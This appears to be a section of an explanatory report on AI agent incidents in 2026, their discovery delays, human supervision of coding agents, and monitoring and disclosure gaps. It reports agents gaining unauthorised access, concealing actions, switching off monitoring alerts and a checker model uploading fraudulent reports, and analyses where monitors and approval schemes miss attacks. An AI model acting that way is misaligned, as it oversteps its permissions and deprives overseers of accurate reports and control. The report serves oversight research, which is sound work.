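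The longest delay between an incident and its discovery in these records is about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. While gathering material in August for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, Anthropic noticed that the search had left out some relevant transcripts. It then found the fourth case, which dated from January.

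| Incident | Began | Discovered | How it came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic was gathering records for METR | Anthropic |
| Unauthorised access by three other Claude models | April, for the earliest | 23 July | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts | Anthropic |
| Purchase with somebody else's wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI identified it | Financiarul |
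| Break-in at Hugging Face | 8 July | By 16 July; OpenAI's role on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it | Fortune |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic found it | Search Engine Journal |
| Actions outside AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team saw unusual data transfers | AISI |

The two shortest delays were in incidents that disturbed something a security team was already watching. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, so nearly all of its three-day delay passed before anyone noticed anything. The alert came from its general security monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise as it ran. A flaw planted in a routine function might disturb nothing until somebody exploits it, so the longer delays probably better indicate how soon operators would find one.

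Slow discovery weakens the protection operators get from catching a frequent attacker early. Suppose a company gives its model 10,000 tasks a week and takes 72 days to discover an attack. The model completes about 103,000 tasks in that time. If it attacks once in 10,000 tasks, it makes about ten attempts. At the running example's miss rate of 36 percent, three or four of them succeed before anyone learns of the first.

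After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages that resemble deferral. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about conspicuous break-ins, but four known cases are too few to establish a miss rate. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. The result also depends on Claude reliably reporting misbehaviour by other Claude models, and the first stage would have missed an attack that involved no internet access.

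Some of the developers' changes let them check an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results.

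### How people supervise agents

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve its actions one at a time or let the software approve them automatically. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 percent for new users.

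Oversight seems to weaken as users gain experience. The share of sessions in which a person approves at least some actions beforehand falls from about 80 percent to under 60 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the longest stretches of unsupervised work have grown sharply, to more than 40 minutes among top users.

The second pair suggests that people become more selective. Digital Watch interprets the interruptions as a sign that users get better at judging when to step in. This is plausible. Approving every step also has a drawback, because someone who sees hundreds of harmless actions in a row is more likely to miss a rare harmful one (the low-prevalence effect).

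But the rise in interruptions is limited evidence that users are paying attention. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt, so some of the increase may only reflect a change in how users stop the agent. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And the figures do not show how many interruptions stopped something harmful and how many just added a detail the user had forgotten.

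The protection that interruptions provide depends on whether harmful work looks different to the user. Users who interrupted 9 percent of turns at random would interrupt 9 percent of the harmful ones, while users who interrupted only when something was wrong could in principle stop nearly all of them. Selective supervision may therefore work well against visible overreach, such as an agent starting to delete the wrong files. If an attack looks like ordinary work, users have no such reason to step in and are likely to interrupt it at close to the random rate. Even a well-chosen interruption can come too late, because one turn may contain many actions. For rare, deliberate attacks, the loss of checks beforehand therefore probably matters more than the gain in interruptions.

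On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. These questions help when the model is honest but unsure what the user wants, but they don't protect against a hostile model, which has no reason to ask about an action it is trying to hide.

Most of the actions in Anthropic's study were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outsiders, were irreversible. So one compromise is to let the software approve routine actions but require a person to approve irreversible ones. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are irreversible, and one of those 100 is an attack. The person would make 100 checks instead of 10,000, and one check in 100 would involve an attack instead of one in 10,000. Both changes should make the person more attentive. However, the compromise would not catch a flaw planted in code, because writing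 a function is easy to undo until somebody runs it.

### What the records leave out

Incident records include only what somebody noticed. AISI calls its counts of cheating lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss cases. The US standards institute NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool detected, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Human confirmation removes false alarms from the count but doesn't find missed cases. If people can audit as few as 50 of every 10,000 tasks, random checks would take a long time to find them.

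An incident also becomes public only if someone decides to publish it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI already knew about the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company said it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that no clear standard existed for reporting such behaviour.

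OpenAI has since adopted rules under which any employee can propose a case for disclosure and technical staff decide whether to publish it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. A developer that searches hard and publishes everything may therefore look worse than one that does neither. The law does not yet correct for this. According to Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project, quoted in Fortune (2026), existing US transparency laws would not cover events like these. A European code sets deadlines of five to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that they run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that takes seven months to notice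 one has not missed a deadline.

In nearly all the published cases, the agent seems to have overreached while trying to complete a task. Anthropic describes most of its October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish. AISI likewise concluded that its agents were trying to solve the exercise. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Such behaviour tends to recur when a task is hard and a restriction blocks the agent, so developers can reproduce it, study it and train against it. They would not have these opportunities with a model that planned to attack only once, during a task of its choosing.

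The lack of planned attacks in the records is only weak evidence that there were none. If monitoring has a 10 percent chance of exposing a planned attack, it would miss a single attack 90 percent of the time, and it would miss all of ten independent attacks about 35 percent of the time. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones, and the same is true of clean tests before use.

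Overreach can also involve deception. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and took steps to conceal something. In five, those steps could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases. On that evidence, the delays in 2026 happened mostly because developers had not applied monitoring, a problem they can fix.

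Later disclosures make that conclusion less secure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. In the 6 October incident on OpenAI's page, a model that OpenAI had assigned to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Neither case shows a plan to attack, but deferral depends on both the monitor and the reviewer, so operators should run them where the untrusted model cannot change them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the disabled alerts, and it is still investigating whether its models tend more widely to avoid monitoring.
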